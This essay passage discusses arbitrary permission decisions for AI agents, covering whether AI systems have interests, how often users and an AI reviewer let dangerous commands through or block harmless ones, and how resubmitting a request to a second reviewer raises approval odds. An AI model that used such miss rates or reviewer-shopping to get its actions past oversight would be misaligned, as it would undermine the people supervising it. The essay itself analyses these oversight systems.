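Whether AI systems have interests of their own is an open question. If they do, arbitrarily refusing a system permission might wrong it as an arbitrary parole denial wrongs a prisoner, but only if the permission would have served those interests. Many permissions just help an agent finish its user's task, and being refused one might not harm the agent. Two copies of a model could also be treated very differently because one user reads every request and another reads none. Treating them fairly would not require more approvals, since a company could be equally strict with both.

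Arbitrary decisions harm people even if AI systems have no interests. If 100 of every 100,000 commands were dangerous, users would let about 86 of them through and the AI reviewer about 11, at the rates in Anthropic's experiment. Users who refused 3% of all requests would refuse about 3,000, many for reasons unrelated to safety, and stop 14 dangerous ones. The AI reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test, so it would block about 400 harmless commands along with 89 dangerous ones.

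Arbitrary decisions also weaken the incentive to make systems safer. Suppose a developer's request has a 20% chance of approval, and months of safety work would raise that to 30%. Submitting the unchanged request to a second reviewer would raise the chance from 20% to 36%.
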